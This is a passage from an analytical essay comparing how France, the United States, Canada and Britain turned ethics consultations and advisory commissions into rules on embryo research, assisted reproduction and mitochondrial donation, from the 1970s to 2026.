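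The code also guarantees respect for the human being from the beginning of its life, but according to *A la recherche de l'embryon…* (Bioy, 2013), the Constitutional Council held in 1994 that this principle does not cover an embryo in a laboratory dish. Bioy, a law professor, concludes with some disapproval that under French constitutional law, all that matters is whether a couple still plans to have a child from the embryo. Like the Warnock committee, France made law without deciding what an embryo is. The research rules were ordinary legislation that any later majority could change. The 1994 version banned experiments on embryos and allowed only studies that did not destroy them.

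### Deadlines that slipped

The legislators of 1994 expected the science to change, so they included a clause requiring Parliament to review the law within five years. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Leonetti, 2010) gives 1999 as the deadline. The CCNE began contributing opinions in 1998, but the revised law was not enacted until 6 August 2004. The clause set no consequence for missing the deadline, and the old law stayed in force in the meantime.

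The 2004 law again promised a review. Parliament had to re-examine the law within five years, and its science office, OPECST, had to evaluate it within four (Vigné, 2019, *Synthèse générale des États généraux de la bioéthique 2018*). The law kept the ban on embryo research in principle, but it created a regulator, the Agence de la biomédecine, which could grant exemptions for five years for research on embryos left over from IVF. Projects had to be likely to allow major therapeutic progress, and there had to be no other method that promised to work comparably well.

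This exemption expired in February 2011, five years after its implementing decree. If Parliament missed a review, nothing changed, but if it let the exemption lapse, the agency would have no legal basis for new permits. The next law came in July 2011, two years after the review was due and five months after the exemption expired. The delay was shorter than the five-year delay of 1999 to 2004, but two cases are too few to show that the expiry date made the difference.

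### The citizens' forums of 2009

The government decided to consult citizens as well as experts for this second revision. The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot-Narquin, did not want a poll because she thought polls add up separate opinions and create the illusion of a demand. A six-member committee chaired by the deputy Jean Leonetti organised the first estates-general of bioethics in the first half of 2009, under the health ministry rather than the CCNE.

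Its core was three citizens' panels of 14 to 17 people. The polling company IFOP recruited the members, considering sex, age, occupation, education, family situation, region, political leaning and religious practice. Lawyers, philosophers, sociologists and doctors taught them over two weekends. In June each panel debated in public with experts and religious representatives and then wrote an opinion. The Marseille panel discussed embryo research and the testing of embryos and fetuses, the Rennes panel discussed assisted reproduction, and the Strasbourg panel discussed organ donation and predictive medicine.

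Anyone else could comment on a website or attend one of about sixty debates organised by university hospitals. The site had more than 70,000 visits but only 1,658 comments, of which 679 were about assisted reproduction and 107 about predictive medicine. Leonetti thought it hard to draw conclusions from these self-selected contributions. The consultation therefore relied mainly on the panels, which had at most 51 members in total.

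According to the official account, *Rapport final* (Graf 2009), the Marseille citizens found a ban with exemptions "ambiguous" and "complicated", and noted that it had not prevented the storage of more than 175,000 surplus embryos. They proposed that nobody should experiment on an embryo that was going to be born, because that would use a future person as an instrument. They would allow scientists to use an embryo under certain conditions if the parents had no further plans for it and it was going to be destroyed anyway.

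Graf describes this as a search for an ethical principle that would justify keeping a ban. It is at least as plausible that the panel wanted to lift the ban on the research that scientists were asking to do. Both readings recurred in later debate. Supporters of the 2013 reform counted the 2009 citizens' panel among those who had already spoken on the question, while Bioy took the same opinion as a sign of mistrust towards embryo research. Although the panel had written its own opinion, politicians could still cite it on either side.

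### What the 2011 law kept and what it added

The law of 7 July 2011 kept the ban on embryo research and made the exemptions permanent. Bioy describes a bitter debate and a very close result. Those who wanted to reverse the ban said it damaged France's reputation and put off foreign research partners. Their opponents replied that scientists could now reprogram adult cells to use in place of embryonic ones. Parliament did not follow the Marseille panel on embryo research, but it did make a smaller change that Mattei had suggested at the Marseille forum. He had said that if one word of the law had to change, it should be "therapeutic". Researchers cannot promise a treatment before they have discovered anything, and the new text instead required the prospect of major "medical" progress.

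Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La balle est dans le camp des parlementaires* reported that the citizens seemed unanimously opposed to surrogacy. The law kept the existing ban, though it might well have done so without the citizens' input.

The more unusual part of the 2011 law concerned procedure. In 2010, Leonetti had introduced a bill to make the estates-general compulsory. He argued that experts could no longer settle such questions alone, and that the CCNE had no mandate to set the law's principles in place of citizens. He still wanted the council to organise the debate, because a government that consults the public on its own plans may use the consultation to promote them.

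Several deputies foresaw problems with relying on the CCNE to call the debates. Olivier Dussopt asked whether Parliament would lose the power to legislate if the council never called one, and hoped that the bill would not delay later reforms. Charles de la Verpillière thought it contradictory to require a consultation before every reform but let the council decide whether to start one. Leonetti answered that lawmakers would have to take account of what the people said, but that this would not prevent reform.

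Article 46 of the 2011 law requires an estates-general before "any reform project" on the ethical and social questions raised by progress in biology, medicine and health. The CCNE organises it after consulting the relevant parliamentary committees and OPECST, and then presents a report, which OPECST evaluates. The debate must include conferences of citizens who are chosen to reflect society's diversity, receive training and publish their recommendations. The law also required its next review within seven years, as CCNE's *Rapport de synthèse* (2018) notes.

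### The 2013 law and the missing consultation

The duty was first seriously tested within about a year. In May 2012, the Paris administrative court of appeal annulled a permit for embryo research at Inserm after a challenge by the Fondation Jérôme Lejeune, which opposes such research. The agency's experts had disagreed about whether another method would work as well, and the court held that the agency had to show that none would. Bioy thinks the judges applied the law faithfully, because courts read exceptions to a ban narrowly. But scientists could hardly prove that no alternative existed when they did not yet know what they would find.

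In December 2012 the Senate passed Senator Jacques Mézard's bill to replace the ban with a system of authorisation. Under the bill, the agency could approve a project if it was scientifically relevant, had a medical purpose, could not be done without embryos given current knowledge, and respected the ethical principles already in the law. Only surplus IVF embryos qualified, with the couple's written consent, and nobody could implant them afterwards. Bioy argues that a permission with conditions differs in court from a ban with exceptions, because research becomes the rule and a refusal has to be justified.

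No estates-general took place, and according to Bioy, nobody consulted the CCNE on the bill. The government used an urgent procedure and a blocked vote, in which deputies must pass or reject the whole text with only the amendments that ministers accept.

Critics objected to the procedure as much as to the content. The deputy Guibal, in *Question écrite n° 17819*, noted that the existing rules were barely a year old and followed a long revision that included the 2009 consultation. Le Fur, in *Question écrite n° 17084*, asked what scientific discovery had made a change necessary. The health ministry replied to Le Fur in May 2013 that only the Constitution or an organic law, which ranks above ordinary laws, could impose such a condition on Parliament, so a later ordinary law could undo an earlier one. The ministry added that the debate had already taken place and that the CCNE had itself recommended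 regulated authorisation. In committee at the Assemblée nationale, a supporter of the bill called the existing ban an unacknowledged authorisation.

More than sixty deputies, including Leonetti, challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, arguing that the majority had used a member's bill to evade the duty to consult. The Council rejected the complaint in a single paragraph of its 1 August ruling, reproduced in AP-HP's *Décision du Conseil constitutionnel n°2013-674 du 1er août 2013* (2013). It held that the duty applied to government bills and had only the force of ordinary law, whereas the Constitution gives members of Parliament the right to propose laws, and no higher rule prevented them from proposing this one. The research minister, Geneviève Fioraso, welcomed the decision as a very positive sign for scientific and medical progress, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le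 Conseil constitutionnel valide le texte autorisant la recherche sur l'embryon*.

Bioy accepts that one majority cannot bind the next by ordinary statute, but finds the rest of the reasoning weak. Bioy argues that an estates-general does not take away anyone's right to propose a law, since it comes after the proposal, and that if the duty covers only government bills, ministers can avoid it by asking a friendly member of parliament to introduce the text. Leonetti's 2010 report had stated that the duty covered every plan for reform.

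The defenders had a fair point on the substance. Citizens had discussed the same question four years earlier, and the 2013 law, passed without a consultation, came closer to the Marseille panel's opinion than the 2011 law, passed after one. But the article made no exception for questions already debated, and if a government can decide for itself when the public has said enough, it has no real obligation to consult. Bioy notes that the left voted for the duty to consult while in opposition and set it aside once in power. He also suspects that the right valued the estates-general in 2011 partly because citizens tended to be cautious about biotechnology.

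The law took effect that August. The duty to consult stayed in the code, but there was no way to enforce it against a member's bill. The CCNE held an estates-general in 2018, before the government's next bioethics bill.

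## United States and Canada, 1974 to 2017: commissions with and without legal effect

French law required politicians to consult before they legislated, but gave nobody a way to enforce this. In 1974 the United States had tried requiring a government department to respond to the advice it received.

The duty came out of a scandal over a US Public Health Service study in Tuskegee, Alabama. In 1932 the Service began observing about 600 Black men there, roughly two-thirds of whom had syphilis. It attracted them with free treatment, food and burials, then withheld penicillin from them for decades after doctors knew it was the best drug. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972. Senators had already discussed a national commission on the ethics of medical science. The National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995) describes hearings on a proposal by Walter Mondale in 1968, but nothing came of the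 proposal until after the Tuskegee scandal.

### A department that had to answer

The U.S. Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research in the *National Research Act* (1974). Exactly five of its eleven members had to be researchers with experience of human subjects, so they were always a minority. The secretary of health, education and welfare had 60 days to publish each of the commission's recommendations and invite comments, then another 180 days to decide whether to act on it. If the secretary refused, he or she had to publish the reasons.

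Congress added a second source of pressure on the most divisive subject, research on living fetuses. It barred the department from funding such research, except to help the fetus survive, until the commission made its recommendations, which were due within four months. People who wanted the research to resume therefore had a reason to push for a quick report.

The commission delivered that report in May 1975, and the department turned it into regulations by July. The fullest account is *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress. It attributes the speed to the duty to respond, which it calls a "forcing clause". It also describes the uproar a year earlier over rules on fetal research that the department's own officials had published. The commission proposed much the same rules and won praise from all sides,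 so the officials had already found a workable answer, but people would not accept it from them.

The commission's best-known text is the Belmont Report of 1978. Tom Beauchamp, a staff member, drafted much of it, and the following year he and James Childress published their four principles of medical ethics. The report sets out three principles for research on people. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, which requires informed consent, and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means weighing the risks of a study against its benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks, and rules out choosing subjects because they are poor, confined or easy to manipulate.

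Principles like these would have done little without the funding rules that enforced them. Any university that wanted a federal grant for research on people needed a review board to check each project in advance. In 1991 more than a dozen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared version of the rules, and in 2017 they issued a major revision that kept the review boards.

The forcing clause worked much less well after 1978, when the commission, the body with the best reason to complain, closed. The department's legal duty had not changed, but it never completed the regulations it had proposed on research with people in mental institutions. The Office of Technology Assessment considers this a violation of the law.

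### How an ethics review became a ban

One of the commission's last successes was securing a partial successor. It recommended a permanent board to review difficult research proposals, and in 1978 the department set up the Ethics Advisory Board rather than explain publicly why it would not. The department's regulations barred federal funding for any research project on human IVF until the board had reviewed it.

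In 1979 the board advised that such research was acceptable under certain conditions. One was that no researcher should keep an embryo beyond 14 days, the same limit the Warnock report proposed five years later. But the law required the secretary to respond only to the National Commission, and no secretary acted on the board's advice.

Congress had meanwhile created another commission, and policymakers failed to see that the two bodies had different jobs. The new commission initially received money intended for the board, which the department disbanded in 1980. The rule requiring the board's review stayed in force, so the government could not fund any IVF research, even though no law forbade it and the only federal body to have studied the question had approved. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, estimated that scientists held back more than 100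 grant applications between 1980 and 1987 because they knew nobody could review them. Officials drafted a charter for a new board in 1988, but the Reagan administration left office without signing it, and the Bush administration did not revive the board.

In both cases, research had to wait for ethical advice. Fetal research waited only a short time because Congress had created the adviser and given it a deadline. With IVF, the executive could block research indefinitely by not appointing advisers, and it never had to defend a ban in public.

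The President's Commission, which had displaced the board, did well between 1980 and 1983. Its statute also contained a forcing clause, but the commission deliberately made few specific recommendations, so agencies had little to answer. Instead, state legislatures across the country based their laws on its definition of death, which covers patients whose whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, and courts drew on its report about ending life-sustaining treatment. Ventilators had made both questions urgent for hospitals and judges, who wanted answers. Evidently, advice can become law even when nobody is required to respond to it, if the people who make the rules already want it.

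Congress then tried running a bioethics committee itself. It set up a supervising board of twelve of its own members, split evenly by party and chamber, to appoint the experts. The appointments took two and a half years, and the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee first met less than a week before its mandate was due to run out. After the committee's second meeting, the senators on the board, divided over abortion, deadlocked on the choice of a chairman. The committee expired in September 1989 without issuing a report.

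### The embryo panel and the funding ban

The Office of Technology Assessment found that budget, mandate, appointments, location, audience, and whether anyone had to respond all affected the success of these commissions. It leaves politics off the list because it considers politics to affect all six. This understates the influence of politics on decisions about embryos and fetuses. In 1988 an NIH panel voted 17 to 4 that the government could fund transplants of tissue from aborted fetuses, with safeguards, but the health secretary extended the existing moratorium anyway. President Clinton lifted it in January 1993, in his first days in office, although the panel's arguments had not changed.

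In June 1993 Congress removed the rule that had blocked IVF research. It also restricted the health secretary's power to withhold money from other approved research on ethical grounds. The secretary would first have to convene an ethics board, and would normally have to fund the research if a majority of the board supported it. The provision was meant to protect scientists from a political veto, but how well it did so depended on who chose the board. In 2020 the Trump administration used it to convene a board on fetal tissue research, which advised against funding 13 of the 14 projects it examined.

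In 1994 the NIH appointed a 19-member Human Embryo Research Panel. That September the panel recommended federal funding for research on embryos, generally up to 14 days of development. It would also have allowed scientists to create embryos for research in a few cases, a question that had split Warnock's committee nine to seven. Critics in Congress complained that the NIH had chosen nobody who opposed embryo research outright. Warnock's committee had included three such opponents, who signed a dissent.

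Clinton rejected part of the panel's advice. On 2 December 1994, the day an NIH advisory committee accepted the panel's report, he announced that no federal money would go to creating embryos for research. Research on embryos left over from IVF could still be funded. But the Republicans had won both chambers of Congress the previous month, and in January 1996, before the NIH had funded any such research, Congress banned federal funding for it too.

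The Dickey-Wicker amendment, named after two Republican House members, forbids the health department to spend money on creating embryos for research, or on research that destroys them or exposes them to more risk than the law allows for a fetus in the womb. Its sponsors attached it to a spending bill that President Clinton needed to keep the government running, and Congress has put the same language in its annual spending laws ever since. Because the amendment is a condition on a budget, it lapses unless Congress renews it, but renewing it takes far less effort than passing a new law on embryos would.

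A funding ban is also narrower than Britain's licensing system, which covers every laboratory, whoever pays for it. The American amendment stops federally funded scientists from doing work that Britain permits, but leaves privately funded scientists with no national time limit. This is unlikely to satisfy people who think an embryo has the moral status of a child, and it doesn't give supporters of research the supervision that reassured the British Parliament.

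### Three presidents, three councils

Between 1995 and 2017, each president set up his own bioethics body by executive order. None of the three bodies could change the amendment, because only Congress had that power.

Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission, chaired by Harold Shapiro, the president of Princeton University, was set up mainly to advise on research with human subjects and the use of genetic information. In 1997, after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, Clinton gave it 90 days to advise on human cloning. It recommended a law against creating a child by cloning, with an expiry date so that Congress would have to reconsider the issue. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted to permit cloned children, but no federal ban passed because members could not agree on whether it should also cover cloned embryos for research. In 1999 the commission advised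 the government to fund both research on embryonic stem cells and the extraction of those cells from leftover IVF embryos. The Clinton administration's lawyers had already found a way to fund the research, by reasoning that a stem cell is not an embryo. Funding the extraction would have required Congress to change the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Conservatives complained that the commission's members were too similar in outlook, and the commission expired in October 2001.

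George W. Bush had by then limited federal funding to stem cell lines that already existed. The President's Council on Bioethics, which he created, had 18 members and a broader, more philosophical mandate. Bush's order allowed it to present competing views instead of seeking agreement. Its chairman, Leon Kass, was a doctor and philosopher who had long opposed human cloning. In 2002 all the council's members opposed cloning to produce children, but they split ten to seven in favour of a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research.

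This council drew the loudest accusations of partisanship. In 2004 the White House did not reappoint Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist who had supported the research and who later won a Nobel Prize, or William May, an ethicist who had voted with her. Critics said the White House was removing dissenters, which Kass denied. The council had published its disagreements more openly than most such bodies, but the president chose its members, and his critics had no reason to trust him to include people who would disagree.

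Barack Obama dismissed the council in June 2009, a few months before its term ended. His spokesman said the new president wanted practical policy advice rather than philosophical discussion. The replacement, led by Amy Gutmann, president of the University of Pennsylvania, had at most 13 members, up to three of whom could come from the government. It sought consensus and took up subjects further from the abortion dispute, such as synthetic biology and the experiments in which American researchers had infected Guatemalans with venereal diseases in the 1940s. It attracted less controversy than Kass's council, perhaps largely because of those subjects. It closed when Obama left office in January 2017, and the new administration did not replace it that year.

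### Canada's royal commission

Canada consulted on a far larger scale than any of these bodies. A coalition of campaigners had demanded a royal commission on new reproductive technologies. Maureen McTeer, a lawyer who served on the commission, recalls in *The Federal Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies* that the coalition drafted a mandate for it and suggested some forty possible members. A briefing by the Library of Parliament (1989) quotes a spokesperson who feared that a patchwork of provincial laws would lead to "reproductive tourism". Brian Mulroney's Conservative government appointed the commission in October 1989, with the paediatrician and geneticist Patricia Baird as chair.

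Canada's Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies collected the opinions of about 15,000 people through hearings, telephone lines, interviews, focus groups and national surveys, according to *The Canadian Encyclopedia*. Warnock's committee had relied mainly on people who chose to write in. More than 300 researchers from 70 disciplines worked for the Canadian commission, which cost about C$28 million and ended in November 1993 with a report of 1,275 pages and 293 recommendations.

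Several commissioners accused Baird of keeping them out of decisions about the research programme, and four of them, including McTeer, went to court. The government dismissed all four in December 1991, leaving five. Prominent women's organisations boycotted the inquiry, although a coalition of women's groups had demanded it. A commission can survive dissent about its subject, as Warnock's did, but this dispute was about who ran the inquiry, and critics could use it to dismiss whatever the commission concluded.

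In its report, *Proceed with care*, the Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies recommended that Parliament ban some practices, including the sale of eggs and sperm, and create a national body to license the rest. It described both as the federal government's responsibility.

By then the Liberals had replaced the government that commissioned it. *Legal Status at the Federal Level of Assisted Human Reproduction in Canada* (Norris and Tiedemann, 2011) describes what followed. In 1995 the health minister asked doctors and scientists to refrain voluntarily from nine practices, including cloning human embryos and commercial surrogacy. A 1996 bill would have made these practices crimes and added a 14-day limit on embryo research, leaving the licensing system to a second bill. The 1996 bill died when Parliament dissolved for the 1997 election. When the government produced a new draft in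 2001, Baird reminded the House of Commons health committee that Canadians had been discussing the subject "for over a decade". The next bill lapsed twice when parliamentary sessions ended, before the Assisted Human Reproduction Act became law in March 2004.

The Liberals had a majority in the Commons throughout, so they could have passed a law much sooner if they had given it priority. Meanwhile, the agencies that fund Canadian research set their own conditions for work on embryos, which researchers had to meet to get grants.

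### The ruling of 2010

The Act banned some activities outright, such as human cloning, payment for surrogacy and the creation of embryos purely for research. It also listed "controlled activities", including most handling of embryos, that would be crimes unless a new federal agency had licensed them. Quebec accepted most of the bans but challenged the licensing scheme in court.

Canada's constitution gives the federal Parliament power over criminal law, and gives the provinces power over hospitals, civil rights and local matters. Parliament had therefore presented the whole scheme as criminal law. Quebec's Court of Appeal rejected this in 2008, holding that a criminal law must suppress some evil, whereas the licensing rules were mainly meant to set uniform standards for an accepted branch of medicine.

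The federal government appealed, and in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010) the nine judges split three ways. Chief Justice McLachlin and three others would have upheld everything because they saw the Act as prohibiting immoral or dangerous conduct, with licences to separate out the harmless cases. Justices LeBel and Deschamps, with two others, would have struck down all the provisions that Quebec challenged because they considered helping infertile people have children a health service. Justice Cromwell, whose vote decided the outcome, upheld the rules on donors' consent, on taking eggs or sperm from minors and on repaying donors' and surrogates' expenses, but rejected the licences for handling embryos and most of the system for collecting patients' information.

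The royal commission had separated practices that nearly everyone condemned from valuable practices that needed supervision. The four judges who sided with Quebec took this as evidence that the second group was not criminal at all. McLachlin replied that the commission's praise for assisted reproduction did not prove that Parliament aimed to promote it. That is a reasonable answer about Parliament's motives, but routine fertility treatment is still hard to describe as something the criminal law exists to suppress. Separating the two groups made the commission's advice sensible as policy, but it also left a federal law based on that advice open to challenge.

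In 2012 Parliament repealed the provisions that the court had found invalid and closed the agency, which had existed since 2006 and cost about C$10.5 million a year. Health Canada, the federal health department, had completed only one set of regulations under the Act, on consent, so the agency never had much to enforce. Quebec had its own rules for clinics, but the provinces generally showed "little inclination" to take over, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The campaigners of 1989 had warned of such a patchwork. The outright bans survived, including one on keeping an embryo beyond 14 days, and they had some force. In 2013 a fertility consultant and her company pleaded guilty to offences that included paying egg donors and surrogates, and paid C$60,000 in fines.

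### What turned advice into rules

Canada's licensing system fell because the federal government lacked the legal power to impose it. More consultation could not have saved it, since nobody in the case disputed that the public had been heard. Washington, also bound by a federal constitution, avoided this problem by attaching conditions to grants. But its rules then applied only to research it funded. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state borrowing for stem cell research, much of which the federal government would not fund.

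A legislative majority matters most when the advice requires a statute, but it does not guarantee one. Canada's Liberals had a majority for a decade before they used it to pass such a statute. In 2006 and 2007, the US Congress passed bills to widen stem cell funding, but President Bush vetoed them and Congress did not override him.

The effect of the duty to respond is harder to assess, because the National Commission also had an easier subject. After Tuskegee, hardly anyone defended experiments without consent, while the embryo panels were caught up in the dispute over abortion. But fetal research was just as close to that dispute, only two years after the Supreme Court had legalised abortion nationwide, and regulations still followed within about two months of the commission's report. This is the best evidence that the commission's design made a difference. Even in that case, the duty applied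 to a department that could write the rules without a vote in Congress and could not resume funding the research until the commission had reported.

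## Britain, 2001 to 2026: how the embryo rules were revised

Unlike the French bioethics laws, Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 set no date for its own review. Parliament revisited it when scientists wanted to do something it did not allow, and their chances depended a good deal on which part of the Act prevented it. Ministers could add to the list of permitted research purposes by regulations, which each House accepts or rejects as a whole, usually after a short debate. Parliament would have to pass a new Act to change the 14-day limit.

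### Stem cells and cloned embryos

The first revision followed the birth of Dolly the sheep and, in 1998, the first human embryonic stem cells grown in a laboratory. These cells can become any tissue in the body, and scientists hoped to use them to repair damage from conditions such as Parkinson's disease. But the 1990 Act allowed embryo research mainly for purposes connected with reproduction and inherited disorders. *Research into Policy* (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) describes how the HFEA and a genetics advisory commission recommended wider purposes in 1998, and how an expert group under the chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, then took up the question. Regulations in 2001 allowed research into serious diseases in general and their treatment, but left the licences and the 14-day limit unchanged. A House of Lords select committee examined the issues only after the regulations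 had passed, and reported in 2002.

Cloning also exposed a gap in the Act, which defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists make a cloned embryo without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. In November 2001 the High Court agreed with anti-abortion campaigners that such embryos fell outside the Act, so anyone could make one without a licence. Parliament hurriedly made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The government won on appeal, and in 2003 the Law Lords confirmed that the Act covered cloned embryos. They reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body, and in 1990 knew of only one way to make them.

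### Hybrid embryos and the 2008 Act

Scientists who wanted stem cells from cloned embryos needed a large supply of eggs, and few women donate eggs for research. Teams in London and Newcastle proposed using cow eggs instead. The resulting embryos would have human DNA in the nucleus and a trace of cow DNA outside it. In December 2006 ministers proposed to ban such embryos, but changed their minds after protests from scientists and patient groups. The HFEA consulted the public in 2007 and licensed both teams in early 2008.

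A joint committee of MPs and peers had meanwhile examined a draft bill to update the whole Act. Catholic bishops campaigned against the clauses on hybrids, but in May 2008 MPs rejected a ban on them by 336 votes to 176. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 permitted hybrid embryos under licence and applied the 14-day limit to them too. It also removed fertilisation from the definition of an embryo, replaced the child's "need for a father" with a need for supportive parenting, and outlawed choosing a baby's sex for social reasons.

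Almost nothing came of the hybrids. By 2008 scientists could reprogram adult cells to behave like embryonic ones without using eggs, and funders lost interest in hybrids. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, later said in a speech (*HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*) that hybrids were a scientific dead end and had not justified the time Parliament spent on them. Parliament wasn't necessarily wrong to allow the research, since an unused permission does little harm. But the many predictions of cures that MPs had heard proved unreliable.

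### Mitochondrial donation

The 2008 Act also forbade doctors to place an embryo with altered DNA in a woman, but let Parliament use regulations to make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. Ministers did not yet intend to use this power.

Mitochondria supply the cell with energy. They carry a small amount of their own DNA, 16,569 base pairs compared with about three billion in the nucleus, and children inherit it only from their mothers. Faults in it can cause blindness, heart failure and early death, and there is no cure. Doctors can test a woman's embryos and choose one with a low level of faulty mitochondria if only some of hers are faulty, but if nearly all of them are, every embryo will be affected.

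Researchers at Newcastle University worked on a way round this called pronuclear transfer. An embryologist fertilises the mother's egg and a donor's egg. Before the chromosomes from egg and sperm come together, the embryologist moves them out of the mother's egg and into the donor's, whose own chromosomes have been removed. In a second method, maternal spindle transfer, the exchange takes place before fertilisation. Either way, the child gets nearly all of its DNA from its parents and its mitochondria from the donor. A girl will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so later generations inherit the change.

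The Newcastle team received a research licence in 2005, and ministers were asked to use the new power in 2010. The HFEA then set up an independent panel to review the science. The panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014, and each time found no evidence that the technique was unsafe for patients. This is weaker than finding it safe, which nobody could establish without letting some women try it. The panel relied on experiments with human eggs and embryos, and on healthy monkeys born after spindle transfer.

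The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that the charitable Nuffield Foundation set up in 1991, reviewed the ethics separately and supported the treatment in June 2012. Britain has no official counterpart to the CCNE, and the council has done much of the same work.

### The public dialogue of 2012 to 2013

Ministers also asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought. The HFEA used five methods, which did not all give the same answer. *Evaluation of the project* (Watermeyer and Rowe, 2013) gives the numbers for each. Organisers held workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London with about 30 people at each. According to Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue* (2015), participants covered a broad range of ages and backgrounds and met twice, so that organisers could follow participants' views as they learned more. Interviewers surveyed 979 people, chosen by quota, in 175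 places. Seven people affected by mitochondrial disease joined a focus group. Anyone could attend open meetings, which drew 53 people in London and 39 in Manchester, or fill in an online questionnaire, which received 1,836 responses.

The HFEA told the government in March 2013 that there was "general support" for the treatment, provided it was safe enough and regulated (quoted in Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations*). The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group critical of human genetic modification, accused the HFEA of misrepresenting the results, pointing out that most people who answered the online questionnaire were opposed (BioEdge, *Three-parent children in UK possible after HFEA report*).

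The HFEA could defend discounting that majority because the respondents were self-selected and, unlike Warnock's committee, it also had a survey and workshops to weigh against their responses. But its phrase "general support" obscured how much the result depended on who was asked. The government's later paper, *Mitochondrial donation consultation*, described the result more fairly, as on balance in favour of carefully controlled use, with a body of opposition.

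Watermeyer and Rowe, whom the sponsors had commissioned, judged the project a success overall. They rated the workshops highest and thought the survey needed more precise questions. They noticed some apathy at the Cardiff workshop, where participants doubted that their views would affect policy.

### The vote, the licences and the births

The government published draft regulations in February 2014 and consulted again. MPs approved the final version on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords followed three weeks later by 280 to 48. Opponents complained that ministers had rushed the regulations. Craven and colleagues, members of the Newcastle team with an obvious interest in the outcome, replied that the debate had lasted seventeen years. They were right about the length, but for most of that time the debate was among scientists, officials and committees, and MPs had ninety minutes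 for the final debate.

The more serious objection was to inherited genetic changes. A group of bioethicists, quoted by BioEdge, wrote that every country that had considered the question prohibited deliberate changes to the DNA that children inherit, and cited a Council of Europe convention. Britain had never signed that convention, so it was not legally bound by it. But many people had thought the moral rule against such changes applied generally, and Parliament now had to argue that mitochondria were a special case.

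Under the regulations, a clinic needs a licence to offer the treatment, and the HFEA must also approve each patient separately. Newcastle opened its service in 2017. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results in July 2025, ten years after the vote. The HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided, and four were pending. It had refused none partly because the clinic had already done much of the patient selection. Doctors had referred 196 women, and many withdrew, were not suitable, or could have their embryos tested instead.

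Seven women had given birth to eight children, including identical twins. Five of the children had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA at birth. In the other three, it made up between 5 and 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in their blood, below the level that causes disease. One child had brief epileptic jerks that stopped without treatment. Another had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, both of which responded to treatment. That child's mother had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy, and McFarland and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the procedure contributed. All eight children were developing normally, but only two had so far had their 18-month assessment. The results are encouraging, but eight children are too few to settle the safety question the panel had left open.

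### Embryos that live for thirteen days

None of these changes altered the 14-day limit, and until 2016 scientists had little reason to ask for more time. That year Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's group at Cambridge kept human embryos alive for 13 days, and a team in New York published similar work. BioEdge reported that the fertility specialist Simon Fishel was already calling for a limit of about 28 days. Zernicka-Goetz also saw benefits in a longer limit, but wanted no change without a consensus among scientists, ethicists and the public.

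The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a workshop on the question and published the results in 2017. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*, the Council's former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, concluded that the participants had found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer, and that Parliament would want a much clearer scientific case.

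Until 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, listed culturing human embryos beyond 14 days as a prohibited activity. That year it took this off the list without setting a new limit. According to *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows, the new guidelines called for meaningful public engagement before countries changed their rules.

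In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a research programme on early development, held a public dialogue with Sciencewise, the government-funded body that supports such exercises. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14 day embryo research limit extension* reported that participants favoured extending the 14-day limit on embryo research but worried that this might lead to genetic engineering of people. The scientists behind the dialogue hoped it would prompt a review of the rule, so they had a stake in the answer, which Warnock did not, though this does not make the participants' views less genuine.

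### From 28 days to 30

In November 2024 the HFEA recommended a longer limit, for reasons that Thompson set out. Very little is known about the weeks after day 14, when some miscarriages and birth defects begin. The HFEA acknowledged that scientists still had plenty to learn about the first two weeks, but thought they would learn different things from later embryos. It proposed a maximum of 28 days, the same limit that the Health Council of the Netherlands had chosen the year before. To go beyond day 14, each research team would have to convince a licence committee that it needed the number of days it requested, and should keep the embryos no longer than its question required.

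The HFEA also argued that since embryo research is lawful, it is ethical to learn as much as possible from every embryo that patients donate. This is a weak argument for any particular limit, because it applies equally on day 14 and day 28. The choice of limit has to be based on something else, such as the embryo's development or what the public will accept.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a much larger review in 2025 and, with Sciencewise, commissioned a dialogue with more than 200 people. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes the dialogue's two parts. The charity National Voices and community organisations held discussions with 129 people from 21 groups, including people whom research often overlooks and people with relevant experience. A citizens' summit of about 100 people, broadly reflecting the population, then met six times in February and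 March 2026. Participants heard from specialists in science, law, ethics and faith, and listened to recorded scenes set in possible futures.

The organisers did not ask participants to vote. The group discussed keeping the limit, moving it, or replacing it with decisions on each project, and disagreed about whether it should change. Most wanted a fixed limit in law, wherever Parliament set it. They wanted research to have a clear justification and strong, open oversight, and they thought it should never reach the point where an embryo could feel pain. They also asked for better information for donors, and for rules that could respond to new evidence about when sentience begins.

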